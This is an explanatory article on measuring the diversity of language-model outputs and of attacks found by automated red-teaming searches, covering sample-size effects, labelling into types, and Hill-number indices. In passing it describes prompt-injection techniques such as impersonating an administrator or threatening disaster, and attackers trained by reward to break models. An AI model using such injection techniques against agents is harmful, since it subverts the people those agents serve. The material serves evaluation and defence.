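# Measuring the diversity of AI outputs and discovered attacks when sample sizes differ

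## Why a larger sample looks more diverse

The diversity of an AI system's outputs depends on how many different kinds of output it produces and how evenly its outputs are spread across them. The question comes up mostly with language models, which write text by drawing words at random from probabilities learned in training, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A model asked repeatedly for story ideas may give fifty different ones or keep rewording the same three. Diversity also matters in red teaming, where security researchers use automated searches to send a model many hostile messages and find the ones that make it misbehave. Developers can fix more flaws after a search that finds ten different ways to break the model than after one that repeats a single trick.

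In both fields, people collect items, sort them into kinds and count the kinds. The count depends on both how varied the source is and how many items were collected. Ecologists have known this for decades, because a net with more insects in it usually holds more species, and most of the statistics come from them. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) describes the number of species in a sample as "highly sensitive to sample size".

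### Types, abundance and richness

A *type* is a class of outputs or attacks that the researcher counts as the same kind, the counterpart of a species. The *sample size*, n, is the number of items, such as valid answers or successful attacks, that the researcher sorts into types. A type's *abundance* is the number of those items that belong to it. *Richness* is the number of different types. Researchers can count the richness of a sample, but they can't directly observe the richness of its source (the model or search that produced it), because that includes types that have not appeared yet. A *singleton* is a type seen exactly once, and a *doubleton* is a type seen exactly twice; f1 and f2 are the numbers of singletons and doubletons. *Effort* is the number of attempts or queries, or the amount of computing time or money, used to get the sample.

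An invented example will serve for the calculations from here on. Two attack searches make 1,000 attempts each against the same model.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (effort) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes (n) | 200 | 40 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 4% |
| Abundance of each type | 110, 50, 20, 8, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Types seen | 10 | 9 |
| Singletons (f1) | 3 | 2 |
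| Doubletons (f2) | 1 | 2 |

A found 10 types and B found 9, but A had five times as many successes (200 versus 40). Two types account for 160 of A's successes, while no type accounts for more than a quarter of B's. Comparing only the number of types ignores both the difference in sample size and how evenly the successes are spread across types.

### The discovery curve

How much should the number of types grow with the sample? Suppose that a source produces type i with probability $p_i$, and that each draw is independent of the others. A single draw misses type i with probability $1-p_i$, so n draws all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The chance that type i appears at least once is therefore $1-(1-p_i)^n$. Adding up these chances over all S types in the source gives the expected number of types in the sample:

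$$E[\text{types in } n \text{ draws}] = \sum_{i=1}^{S}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

(The addition is legitimate even though the types compete for places in the sample, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.)

Two imaginary woodlands, which Gotelli, Chao and Colwell (2024), in *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity*, use to illustrate unevenness, make the formula concrete. Each has 20 species of tree. In the even woodland every species makes up 5% of the trees. In the uneven one a single species makes up 81%, and the other 19 make up 1% each. The formula gives these expected counts:

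| Trees examined | Species seen, even woodland | Species seen, uneven woodland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 13.0 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| 500 | 20.0 | 19.9 |

When Gotelli and his co-authors drew two random samples of 20 trees from each woodland, they got 15 and 13 species from the even one and three and four from the uneven one, about what the formula predicts. If one surveyor examines 20 trees in the even woodland and another examines 200 in the uneven one, they will report about 13 and 17 species respectively. The uneven woodland will look more diverse, even though four in five of its trees are the same species.

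A discovery curve plots the number of types found against the number of draws (ecologists call it a "species accumulation curve"). Its slope after n draws is the chance that the next draw brings a new type, which on average is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. Every term in that sum shrinks as n grows, so the curve keeps getting flatter. It climbs quickly at the start because the common types turn up almost at once. The remaining gains come from rare types, which take longer to find. A type with a probability of 1%, for example, takes 100 draws on average to appear for the first time. In the uneven woodland, the chance that the next tree belongs to a new species is 34% after one tree, 16% after 20 and 2.5% after 200.

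The curve also flattens sooner when the researcher sorts results into fewer types. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) searches for attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its first 500 successes covered all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies, so neither count could rise further. Pairing risks with strategies makes 108 possible types, and those counts could still rise. The search had reached more than 95 pairs with attacks through the agent's internal state and more than 65 with attacks through its environment. Gotelli and Colwell (2001) write in *Quantifying biodiversity* that raw counts are safe to compare only once the curves have reached a clear plateau, which never happens for many groups of animals.

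Dividing the number of types by the sample size does not correct for unequal samples, because types do not accumulate in proportion to sample size. Search A would score 10/200 = 0.05 and search B 9/40 = 0.225, which makes B look four and a half times as diverse. In the even woodland, the same calculation gives 0.64 species per tree after 20 trees and 0.10 after 200, though the woodland has not changed. The same problem arises when chemists generate molecules by computer. *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery* (2025) varied the number of designs from a hundred to a million and found that the share of unique designs fell as the number grew, and that the ranking of the models could change with it. The paper calls this the "size trap".

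Sample size also affects other kinds of diversity score. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) points out that entropy-based scores, which take abundances into account, rise with sample size. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), a score based on pairs of outputs tended to fall as samples from the same model got larger. *Crystalite* (2026), a paper on generating crystal structures, distinguishes between two kinds of quantity. Some describe a typical item, such as the share of valid outputs, and can be estimated from a random subset. Others are "sample-extensive", meaning that they depend on how many items the researcher generated. The number of distinct types is one of these, and *Crystalite* recommends comparing such figures only at matched sample sizes. An attack success rate, by contrast, can be compared between a small sample of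 attempts and a large one, although the small sample gives a noisier estimate.

### How samples come to differ in size

Sending every model the same number of prompts rarely produces samples of equal size, because the number of items a researcher counts also depends on what happens after the prompts are sent.

Sample sizes can differ because models refuse prompts at different rates. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), models' refusal rates were as far apart as 44% and 23% on one set of questions, and 73% and 58% on another. At the first pair of rates, a thousand prompts would leave 560 answers from one model and 770 from the other. Refusals can also change which kinds of answers are in the sample. In a test described in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models answered in the role of 627 personas. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused at least once for 107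 of them, and more often when the persona was a teenager or very religious. Trimming the other models' samples to the same size would not restore those missing answers.

Validity filters remove more responses. *MAEBE* (2025), which examines groups of models that answer questions together, used a language model to screen every response. The screener marked 24.9% of the responses from Google's model as empty or irrelevant and 23.9% of those from Llama as off topic, while the other models lost very few.

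The gap tends to be widest in attack searches, where only successes count. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one model to attack another by rewarding it for each success. Every batch held 1,536 attacks, and the number that a classifier judged successful ranged from 40 to 889. Tava also sorted the successes into seven families, such as role play or a request framed as fiction. The untrained attacker's 20 successes fell into three families, and the 541 successes from the first three batches of each run fell into all seven. It looks as though training had more than doubled the variety. Yet if one puts the shares of those 541 successes into the formula above, 20 draws from that very mix would show only 4.6 families on average, so sample size alone could account for more than half of the gap. (The comparison is rough, since the two sets of attacks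 came from different prompts.)

Sometimes there are too few successes to compare. *ASPIRE* (2026), another search for weaknesses in AI agents, left the rival methods out of its diversity analysis for this reason. Checking whether the findings are real can also leave too few. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), a single 180-second search reported 26 findings, of which 5 proved to be real attacks, all of one type. Three 60-second searches reported 7 between them, of which 3 were real, covering two types. Three searches with different strategies reported 16, of which 2 were real, each of a different type. With numbers that small, one more lucky find could change the ranking.

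More successes do not always mean more types, though, because a large enough difference between the sources can outweigh the advantage in sample size. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites results for two versions of the ASPIRE search. The version that only explored had a lower success rate than the version that only exploited what had already worked (40.0% against 45.5%), but it found more unique vulnerabilities (81 against 24).

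Deduplication, the removal of repeated items, shrinks a repetitive sample more than a varied one, so the size of the remaining sample already partly reflects diversity. It also erases each type's abundance. In the invented example, keeping one attack of each type would leave A with ten items and B with nine. Every type would then be a singleton, and a type seen 110 times would be indistinguishable from a type seen once.

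Finally, one answer may contain many items. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of factual claims in answers from 27 systems. They split 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, about 41 per response. A model that writes longer answers can therefore supply a larger sample of claims from the same number of prompts.

### What "more diverse" can mean

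"More diverse" can refer to any of three quantities, and search A may score higher than search B on one but lower on another.

**Types found for a given effort.** A finds 10 types per thousand attempts and B finds 9. Gotelli and Colwell call the ecological version of this measure "species density", the number of species in a given area. It is the right measure for a team with a fixed budget that wants to find as many weaknesses as possible before a release. For that team, A's higher success rate is an advantage and needs no correction. The result depends on the unit of effort, however. *GPT-Red* (2026), from OpenAI, plots successes against the tokens (word fragments) used by the attacking model. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a "discovery rate" of unique vulnerabilities per unit of time, which tends to fall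 as a search runs longer because the discovery curve flattens. Damianakis and Psounis compare attackers given equal amounts of computation, because 100 attempts by their own search can use less computation than 10 by a rival. Fixing the effort in any of these units still leaves the sample size to chance, since another thousand attempts by B might well produce 34 successes, or 46.

Comparing **variety among equal numbers of successes** removes the effect of the success rate. It suits a developer who will pick 40 attacks from each search to train a defence and wants the more varied 40. Rarefaction first reduces A's sample to B's size. The result can reverse a comparison made at equal effort. Gotelli and Colwell describe an experiment on stream invertebrates in which disturbed surfaces held fewer species per sample than undisturbed ones, but more species for a fixed number of animals. Disturbance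 had reduced the number of animals, which lowered the species count per sample. In their view, neither quantity is the correct one in general.

Comparing samples of equal size can also mislead. Wright and colleagues give the example of a narrow model and a varied one. The same n may be enough to capture all of the narrow model's claims but miss many of the varied model's rarer ones, so the comparison understates how much more diverse the varied model is. They therefore compare samples at equal coverage, meaning that the types already seen make up the same share of each model's output.

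**Total types the source could produce.** A defender who expects patient attackers cares about everything a search would find if it ran indefinitely. Similarly, a researcher may want to know how much a model could say on a subject. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) asked each model 1,000 times for one possible use of language models, then estimated how many different answers it could give, including those that never appeared. The rarest types provide most of the information for such an estimate. A search is very unlikely to miss a type that succeeds 110 times, but it could easily have missed a singleton, which it found only once. If it found several singletons, it probably missed other types that are just as rare. Search A has three singletons and search B has two, so their totals of 10 and 9 types are probably both incomplete.

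## Sorting outputs and attacks into types

Search A has three singletons only because whoever labelled its 200 successes decided that three of them were unlike all the others. A different labeller might have found two, or six. Researchers have to draw the boundaries between types of text themselves, and their choices affect every number that follows.

### From raw outputs to counts

In most studies, researchers collect outputs, discard the invalid ones, split answers that contain several items, group the items into types and count the items in each. Their choices at each step can change the result.

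Researchers collecting attacks have to decide when to stop. Damianakis and Psounis search for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, web page or other content that an AI agent reads. Their search moves on from a scenario as soon as one injection succeeds. This saves money, but techniques tried early are more likely to enter the sample than those tried late.

The rule for which outputs count as valid can change which source looks more varied. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* asked models to list mathematical theorems and counted the different valid names under two reasonable rules. When a name had to contain the word "theorem", GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 868 and Mistral 7B produced 753. When lemmas, laws, conjectures and similar results also counted, Mistral 7B produced more, with 1,313 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 1,266.

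Splitting an answer into items is also partly a matter of judgement. "Paris is the capital and largest city of France" could be one claim or two. Wright and colleagues had a language model extract claims from three sentences at a time, and tested three prompts. The simplest prompt missed an average of 0.06 claims per passage. They chose one that missed 0.25 because they cared more about faithfulness to the text, on which it scored slightly higher (4.69 against 4.58 on a five-point scale).

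The grouping step usually leaves the most room for choice.

### Exact matches and outside identifiers

The simplest rule is that two items belong to the same type if their text is identical, perhaps ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Exact matching works for numbers, names and one-word answers. It is the finest grouping possible, so it treats "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras" as two types. With whole sentences, nearly every item becomes its own type, so the number of types gives little information beyond the sample size.

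If items have already been catalogued, an outside identifier can match different wordings of the same item. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* counted two theorem names as one type if they led to the same web page, and two disease names as one type if they had the same number in the Disease Ontology, a catalogue of 11,872 diseases. The catalogue's editors therefore set the granularity (how finely the types divide the items). Anything missing from the catalogue is dropped. The theorem lookup was also used to reject invented theorems, so it would have rejected a real but obscure theorem that had no page of its own. Obscure items are also the most likely to be singletons.

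### Fixed taxonomies

No complete list of possible attacks exists, but researchers can list types in advance and assign each attack to one of them. The taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its 6 classes divide into 34 techniques, which divide into 132 sub-techniques. Whether two attacks count as the same type depends on the level used. For example, an injection that claims to come from an administrator and one that threatens a disaster if the agent delays belong to the same class, social engineering, but use different techniques.

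A fixed taxonomy lets different studies use the same boundaries, but it limits richness to the number of types it contains. Tava's trained attacker reached that limit when it filled all seven families. Two searches that both find all six classes of prompt injection will tie on richness even if one is far more varied.

A fixed taxonomy also has no place for an attack that works in a way nobody has catalogued. The labeller must put it under the nearest heading, leave it out, or file it under "other", where ten unrelated new attacks would count as one type. A fixed taxonomy is therefore a poor way to find out whether a search has discovered anything new. Extending the list changes the scores of earlier searches when coverage is reported as a share of the taxonomy, as Damianakis and Psounis do. A search that covered 17 of 34 techniques would score 50%, but if researchers then added six techniques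 to the list, the same successes would score 42.5%.

Some real attacks also belong to several types. Labellers in that study could give an injection more than one label, and they assigned an average of 2.1 sub-techniques to injections from the study's own sweep of the taxonomy but five or six to those from rival attackers. The discovery curve in the previous section assumed that each draw belongs to exactly one type. If each attack can count towards several types, a search that combines techniques will cover more of the list with the same number of successes.

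### Clustering by embedding distance

If no suitable list of types exists, researchers can derive the types from the data. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and lower for texts with less in common. A clustering program then groups texts that are closer than some threshold.

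The threshold sets how finely outputs are divided into types, and changing it can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each produce five recipes. The first produces five different tomato soups, and the second produces the same tomato soup in three wordings and the same chocolate cake in two. With a strict threshold, the first model has five types and the second has two. With a loose one, all the soups merge, so the first model has one type and the second still has two. A researcher who tries several thresholds and reports only one can therefore determine which model appears more diverse, perhaps without meaning to.

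In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of threshold can affect the number of types found in real data. For each of five tasks, they collected 180 short instructions that might improve a model's performance when added to a prompt, and grouped them by shared words. Word overlap is a cruder measure of similarity than embeddings, but the threshold works the same way. When two instructions had to share at least half of their combined vocabulary to count as the same type, nearly every instruction was its own type, and the number of types appeared to have no limit. When they had to share only a quarter, the estimated total was finite, ranging from about 191 types for one task to about 550 for another. They conclude that whether new types run out depends on the granularity of the grouping, not on the task.

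A second weakness of embeddings is that two sentences can have similar embeddings but different meanings. Wright and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. Only a threshold above 0.94 would separate these two sentences, and it would probably separate many paraphrases as well.

### Clustering by mutual entailment

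One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Under mutual entailment, two texts belong to the same type only if each entails the other. The two sentences about Shannon fail this test because they contradict each other. "Shannon was born in Michigan in 1916" entails "Shannon was born in 1916", but not the other way round, so these also belong to different types. The definition sets most of the granularity, so there is less to adjust than with a similarity threshold. The types are narrow because any extra detail creates a new one.

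Researchers use a trained model to judge entailment. Testing every pair among millions of claims would take too long, so Wright and colleagues compare each claim in turn with the six most similar earlier ones. In a trial with ten candidates, 98.4% of matches were among the first six. If the claim and a candidate entail each other, the claim joins that candidate's cluster. If several candidates match, it joins the cluster of the strongest one, and if none match, it starts a new cluster. A final step breaks up clusters of more than 100 claims.

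With this method, a claim needs to match only one member of a cluster to join it, so a chain of near-paraphrases can link claims that don't mean the same thing. The entailment model may also fail to recognise a paraphrase, which then starts its own cluster.

Wright and colleagues used a language model to compare their entailment clusters with clusters based on embeddings alone. In this comparison, the embedding method merged claims too much, and its clusters scored 3.48 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.17 for the entailment clusters. More tuning might have improved the embedding clusters. But entailment split claims too much. When the model was shown a cluster and claims left outside it, it classified 13.8% of those claims as belonging in the cluster, against 0.4% for the embedding method.

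### Why one wrong label matters so much

A few wrong labels harm diversity estimates more than they harm many other measurements, because diversity estimates rely heavily on the rarest types. If someone wrongly labels a paraphrase as a new type, it becomes a *false singleton*. By contrast, if a judge wrongly counts one extra success for search B, its attack success rate only goes from 4.0% to 4.1%.

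Two simple estimates show the effect. Sample coverage is the share of the source's probability that belongs to types already seen. The missing mass is the rest, which is the chance that the next independent draw is a new type. A quick estimate of the missing mass is $f_1/n$, the share of items that are singletons. A common estimate of the number of types missed, in its simplest form, is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. The table applies both estimates to search B's 40 successes, first with correct labels and then with one mistake.

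| Labels for search B | Types seen | f1 | f2 | Estimated missing mass | Estimated unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5% | 1 |
| One attack wrongly split off from the largest type | 10 | 3 | 2 | 7.5% | 2.25 |
| One attack wrongly split off from a doubleton | 10 | 4 | 1 | 10% | 8 |
| One singleton wrongly merged into the largest type | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2.5% | 0.25 |

In the second row, one wrong label in 40 raises f1 from 2 to 3. The estimated missing mass grows by half, the estimate of unseen types more than doubles, and B ties with A on types seen. Splitting a doubleton is worse because it replaces the doubleton with two singletons, which raises the estimated total from 10 types to 18. Wrongly merging types has the opposite effect and makes a sample look more complete than it is.

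A larger sample does not fix the problem. Biologists who identify microbes from DNA face it too, because an error in reading the DNA of a common microbe can look like a new species. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) simulated communities of 2,000 species in which each item had a 10% chance of being mistaken for a new species. Without errors, the number of singletons eventually fell as the sample grew, because the rare species turned up a second time, but with errors it kept rising. A 10% error rate produces about 1,000 false singletons in a sample of 10,000, so the estimated missing mass can't fall much below 10%, however large the sample, even if the sample already contains every species.

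Grouping errors distort comparisons most when the error rate differs between sources. If one model phrases the same idea in many ways and another repeats it word for word, the grouping method is more likely to wrongly split the first model's idea into several types. The first model will then seem to have more ideas even if only its wording is more varied.

### Correcting the number of singletons

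Chiu and Chao's remedy is to ignore the observed number of singletons and estimate the true number from the types seen two, three and four times (f2, f3 and f4). A reading error usually produces a sequence that nobody sees again, so it inflates f1 and leaves the other counts roughly right. Their estimate for a large sample is

$$\hat f_1=\frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3}+2f_2\left(\frac{f_2}{3f_3}-\frac{f_3}{4f_4}\right)$$

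The first term is a minimum for the expected f1 in a large sample, calculated from f2 and f3. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the expected values of all three depend on the same underlying probabilities. The second term estimates how far the true value lies above that minimum.

Chiu and Chao applied the formula to virus DNA from pig faeces and from reclaimed water. The pig sample had 8,025 singletons among 9,988 sequences, with f2 = 605, f3 = 129 and f4 = 41. The first term comes to roughly 1,890 and the second adds about 940, for an estimate of 2,831 true singletons. For the water sample, the correction reduced the singleton count from 7,986 to 2,105. The estimated minimum number of types fell from 62,057 to 10,261 for the pig sample and from 70,299 to 7,134 for the water. False singletons can therefore change which sample has the higher estimate, although Chiu and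 Chao warn that two minimums can't settle which community is richer in total.

The correction only partly carries over to AI outputs because it needs a large sample, which many attack searches don't have. For search B, f3 is zero, so the formula divides by zero. Search A has one type at each of the three counts, which gives an estimate of 0.83 singletons instead of the observed 3. If A had one more type with three successes, the estimate would be −0.33. In *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, Kortmann, Chao and colleagues (2025) had to adapt the method for DNA from insect traps because sparse samples could also give negative results there.

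Mistakes in grouping text also follow a different pattern from mistakes in reading DNA. A model may use the same unusual wording several times. If the grouping method fails to recognise it, it creates a false doubleton or a larger false group, and the counts that the formula relies on are wrong too. Chiu and Chao suggest a way to estimate f2 from f3, f4 and f5 when doubletons are also in doubt, but it makes the final result noisier. The formula's estimate can also be too low when a few types are very common and the sample is fairly small, which may well be the case for language models. For a collection of many thousands of claims, a large gap between the observed and estimated f1 is a good reason to inspect the labels, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

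Removing singletons is risky in a small sample. Kortmann and colleagues removed the estimated surplus of singletons at random, repeated the process five times and found only minor differences. Random removal is reasonable with thousands of types, but if search B had two real singletons and one false one, removing one at random would delete a real type two times out of three. Deleting every singleton is worse, because it sets f1 to 0, which makes the estimated missing mass zero for any sample. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* reports that one popular tool for cleaning DNA data removes singletons and another keeps them, so estimates of richness are hard to interpret unless researchers name the tool they used.

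### Checking the labels

With text, a more direct remedy is to read the singletons. Searches A and B have five between them, and a person could compare each with the larger types in a few minutes. In a large study, a random sample of singletons and doubletons would suffice. An overall agreement rate is not enough, because it mostly reflects the common types. Someone who mislabelled all three of search A's singletons and nothing else would still label 98.5% of its attacks correctly.

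Wright and colleagues checked both kinds of error. Two people rated how well the claims in 100 clusters belonged together, and their ratings correlated only moderately (0.44, where 1 is perfect). They also judged 360 ungrouped claims and agreed 87% of the time on whether a claim belonged in the cluster next to it. A third person settled the disagreements. If people often disagree about what counts as the same claim, no automatic method can resolve the disagreement, and small differences in the number of types deserve little weight.

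Comparing results at several granularities shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of boundaries. This means counting types at every level of a taxonomy, or repeating a clustering analysis over a range of thresholds chosen before looking at the results. If one source leads throughout, the choice of granularity did not produce the lead. Finer levels also bring more labelling errors. Damianakis and Psounis used three separate calls to a language model to label each attack, and the average overlap between the labels was 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques.

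All the sources in a comparison should go through the same labelling procedure, and the labeller shouldn't know which source an item came from. Damianakis and Psounis gave their labelling model only the text of each attack, without the name of the attacker or the technique it was meant to use. They kept a label if at least two of the model's three calls gave it. Only 73% of the successful attacks from their own sweep contained the sub-technique assigned to them, so using the search's own labels would have misstated its variety.

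However, agreement between three calls to the same model can't reveal mistakes that all three make, so a human check is still necessary. In this study, one author judged 120 labels on which trial runs had disagreed, so the check couldn't catch errors the runs had in common.

Labelling can also make sample sizes unequal again. The model provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls, and Damianakis and Psounis excluded any attack left with fewer than two sets of labels. On one benchmark, they lost 10% of one rival attacker's successes and 5% of another's this way, but at most three successes from any of their own runs.

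## Diversity indices and what each one weighs

Once researchers have settled the labels, they can describe each search by a list of abundances. A diversity index turns this list into a single number, and indices differ mainly in how much a rare type adds to that number.

### Richness, entropy and the Gini–Simpson index

Let $p_i$ be the share of items that belong to type $i$. Richness, $S$, is the number of types, so a type counts the same whether it accounts for half of the items or one in a million.

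Shannon entropy comes from the mathematics of communication. It measures how uncertain one should be about the type of an item drawn at random:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all items belong to one type and reaches its maximum, ln S, when all types are equally common. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, explains that entropy with base-2 logarithms, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes/no questions a perfect questioner needs to identify an item's type. The calculations below use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats.

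The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two random draws from the source belong to different types:

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

Search A has an entropy of 1.30 nats and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.623. Search B has 1.95 nats and 0.835. B therefore leads on both, although A has more types. The reason is visible in how much A's commonest and rarest types contribute to each sum:

| Share of search A's total | Largest type (110 successes) | Three singletons together |
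|---|---|---|
| Richness | 10% | 30% |
| Entropy | 25% | 6% |
| Sum of squared shares | 80% | 0.02% |

A's lead in richness depends on its singletons, which hardly affect the other two indices.

### Hill numbers

Hill (1973), in *Diversity and Evenness*, brought the three indices together in one formula with an adjustable order, q:

$${}^qD=\left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At q = 0 every term in the sum is 1, so the Hill number is richness, and at q = 2 it is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. At q = 1 the exponent would divide by zero, so we take the limit as q approaches 1. The logarithm of the Hill number is $\ln(\sum_i p_i^q)/(1-q)$, whose numerator and denominator both approach zero. The ratio of their derivatives approaches $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is the entropy H, so the Hill number of order 1 is $e^H$. As q grows without limit, the Hill number approaches one divided by the share of the most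 common type.

Leinster's book *Entropy and diversity* (2020), which shares its title with Jost's article, explains a Hill number as the average rarity of an item, where q determines the kind of average. The rarity of a type is $1/p_i$, so A's largest type has a rarity of 1.8 and each singleton has a rarity of 200. Order 0 uses the ordinary mean, which a few very large values can pull up. Order 1 uses the geometric mean. Order 2 uses the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the low rarities of the common types.

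| Order | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 10 | 9 |
| q = 1 | 3.67 | 7.01 |
| q = 2 | 2.65 | 6.06 |
| q → ∞ | 1.82 | 4.00 |

All these values are *effective numbers*. A source with S equally common types has a Hill number of S at every order. Search A found ten types, but at q = 1 it is only as diverse as a source with 3.67 equally common types.

Richness can stay flat while the effective number changes a lot. In American census samples, van Dam (2019, *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*) found that the number of different industries stayed between about 120 and 140 from 1850 to 2010. But the effective number at q = 1 rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960, because employment spread out across industries that already existed.

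Hill numbers ignore how different the types are from each other. In Leinster's example, a forest of ten equally common species of larch gets the same score as one with ten very different kinds of tree. Other scores, such as the Vendi score, take similarity into account.

### Why ratios of entropy mislead

Hill numbers satisfy the *replication principle*: when two equally large sources have the same diversity and share no types, pooling them doubles the Hill number. This makes it reasonable to say that a source with twice the Hill number of another is twice as diverse.

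Entropy and the Gini–Simpson index don't behave this way. Doubling the number of equally common types always adds 0.69 nats (one bit) to the entropy. Going from eight equally common types to sixteen raises the entropy from 3 bits to 4, an increase of a third, and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.875 to 0.938, an increase of 7%.

Suppose a labeller splits every attack type in the two searches into two equal halves, say attacks in English and attacks in French. This changes both searches in the same way, so a sensible comparison between them should stay the same.

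| Index | B divided by A | B divided by A after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| Gini–Simpson | 1.34 | 1.13 |
| Hill number, q = 1 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Hill number, q = 2 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Percentage changes in entropy can be just as misleading. In an example that Leinster adapts from Jost, a plague wipes out 90% of a million equally common species, and entropy falls by 17%. If a community of four equally common species loses one, entropy falls by 21%.

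Jost also uses real data on butterflies from the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest, two groups with very different species. A popular similarity measure divides the average Gini–Simpson index of the two groups by the index of the pooled data. It gave 0.95, which suggests the groups were nearly identical. The same ratio calculated with Hill numbers was 0.59, close to the 0.50 that two groups with no species in common would give.

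Ranking sources by entropy H gives the same order as ranking them by $e^H$, so no conversion is needed. The same is true of the Gini–Simpson index, which converts to the Hill number of order 2 as $1/(1 - \text{index})$. Researchers who want to say *how much* more diverse one model is than another should convert first.

### Diversity profiles

A diversity profile is a graph of the Hill number against q. It never rises, and it is flat only if all types are equally common. A steep drop at the left means that many types are rare. Leinster plots the profile of the eight species of great ape. Humans make up 99.99% of the individuals, so the profile starts at 8 and falls almost immediately to just above 1.

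If one source's profile is above another's at every order q, the choice of q doesn't affect their ranking. If the profiles cross, the ranking depends on how much weight we choose to give rare types. Crossing is common in real data. Leinster examined published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites off Norway and found that the profiles crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites.

The profiles of searches A and B cross near q = 0.1, so A scores higher only when rare types count almost as much as common ones. That could still matter to a defender who must block every kind of attack, since a single unblocked type may be enough for an attacker. Orders 1 and 2 are more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a batch of attacks is repetitive, and B scores much higher on both. Leinster recommends reporting the whole profile, partly because it prevents researchers from picking the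 index that suits their conclusion. Reporting orders 0, 1 and 2 provides most of that protection with no extra effort.

The crossing is also somewhat uncertain, because it depends on A's lead of one type at q = 0 (richness), the order that unequal sample sizes distort most.

### How sample size affects each order

Suppose search A had stopped after 40 successes, with abundances of 22, 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1. This is fairly typical for a sample of that size from A's mix.

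| Order | A with 200 successes | A with 40 successes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| q = 1 | 3.67 | 3.46 | −6% |
| q = 2 | 2.65 | 2.64 | Less than 1% |

Each rare type that the smaller sample misses lowers richness by one, but lowers the entropy only a little and the sum of squares hardly at all. Chao, Kubota and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying sample completeness and comparing diversities among assemblages*, therefore describe richness as the hardest of the three to estimate. They also warn that observed Hill numbers of every order depend on sample size, so switching from richness to entropy reduces the problem but does not remove it. Researchers can calculate Hill numbers at a common sample size (rarefaction) or correct each index for its bias (its average error over many samples).

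### Correcting entropy

The obvious way to estimate entropy is to put the observed shares into the formula. This *plug-in* estimate is too low on average. Observed shares vary randomly around the true ones, and because the curve $-p\ln p$ bends downwards, these errors lower the result more than they raise it.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of the bias. For a large sample, the average shortfall from type i is about the variance of its observed share divided by $2p_i$. The variance is $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, so the shortfall is $(1-p_i)/(2n)$. Adding this up over all S types gives

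$$\text{bias}\approx-\frac{S-1}{2n}$$

The *Miller–Madow correction* adds (S − 1)/(2n) back to the entropy estimate. S is the true number of types, which researchers rarely know, so the usual version substitutes the number observed, as *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) notes. With this substitution, search A's entropy rises by 9/400 = 0.0225 nats and search B's by 8/80 = 0.1. The Hill numbers of order 1 go from 3.67 to 3.76 for A and from 7.01 to 7.75 for B. B changes more because its sample is smaller. Both searches have probably missed some types, so the correction is probably still too small. If B's source had 15 types, its corrected Hill number would be 8.35.

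The correction matters less when samples are equal in size. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled five completions at each step of a model's reasoning and tracked whether the entropy of the answers kept falling. The correction could add as much as 0.4 nats to a single estimate, but it could not have changed whether any chain of reasoning met that test. Among samples of five, one with more distinct answers always has higher entropy and also gets a larger correction.

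The formula for the bias is inaccurate when there are many types relative to items. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, simulated a source with 1,000 types and drew 1,000 items. Only 141 types appeared, and the 859 missing types caused most of the plug-in estimate's bias even though their combined probability was less than 5%. The curve $-p\ln p$ is very steep near zero, so setting a small probability to zero removes far more entropy than its size would suggest. *Berry-Esseen bounds for estimators of entropy and diversity indices on countable alphabets* (2026) has to treat entropy separately from other indices for the same reason.

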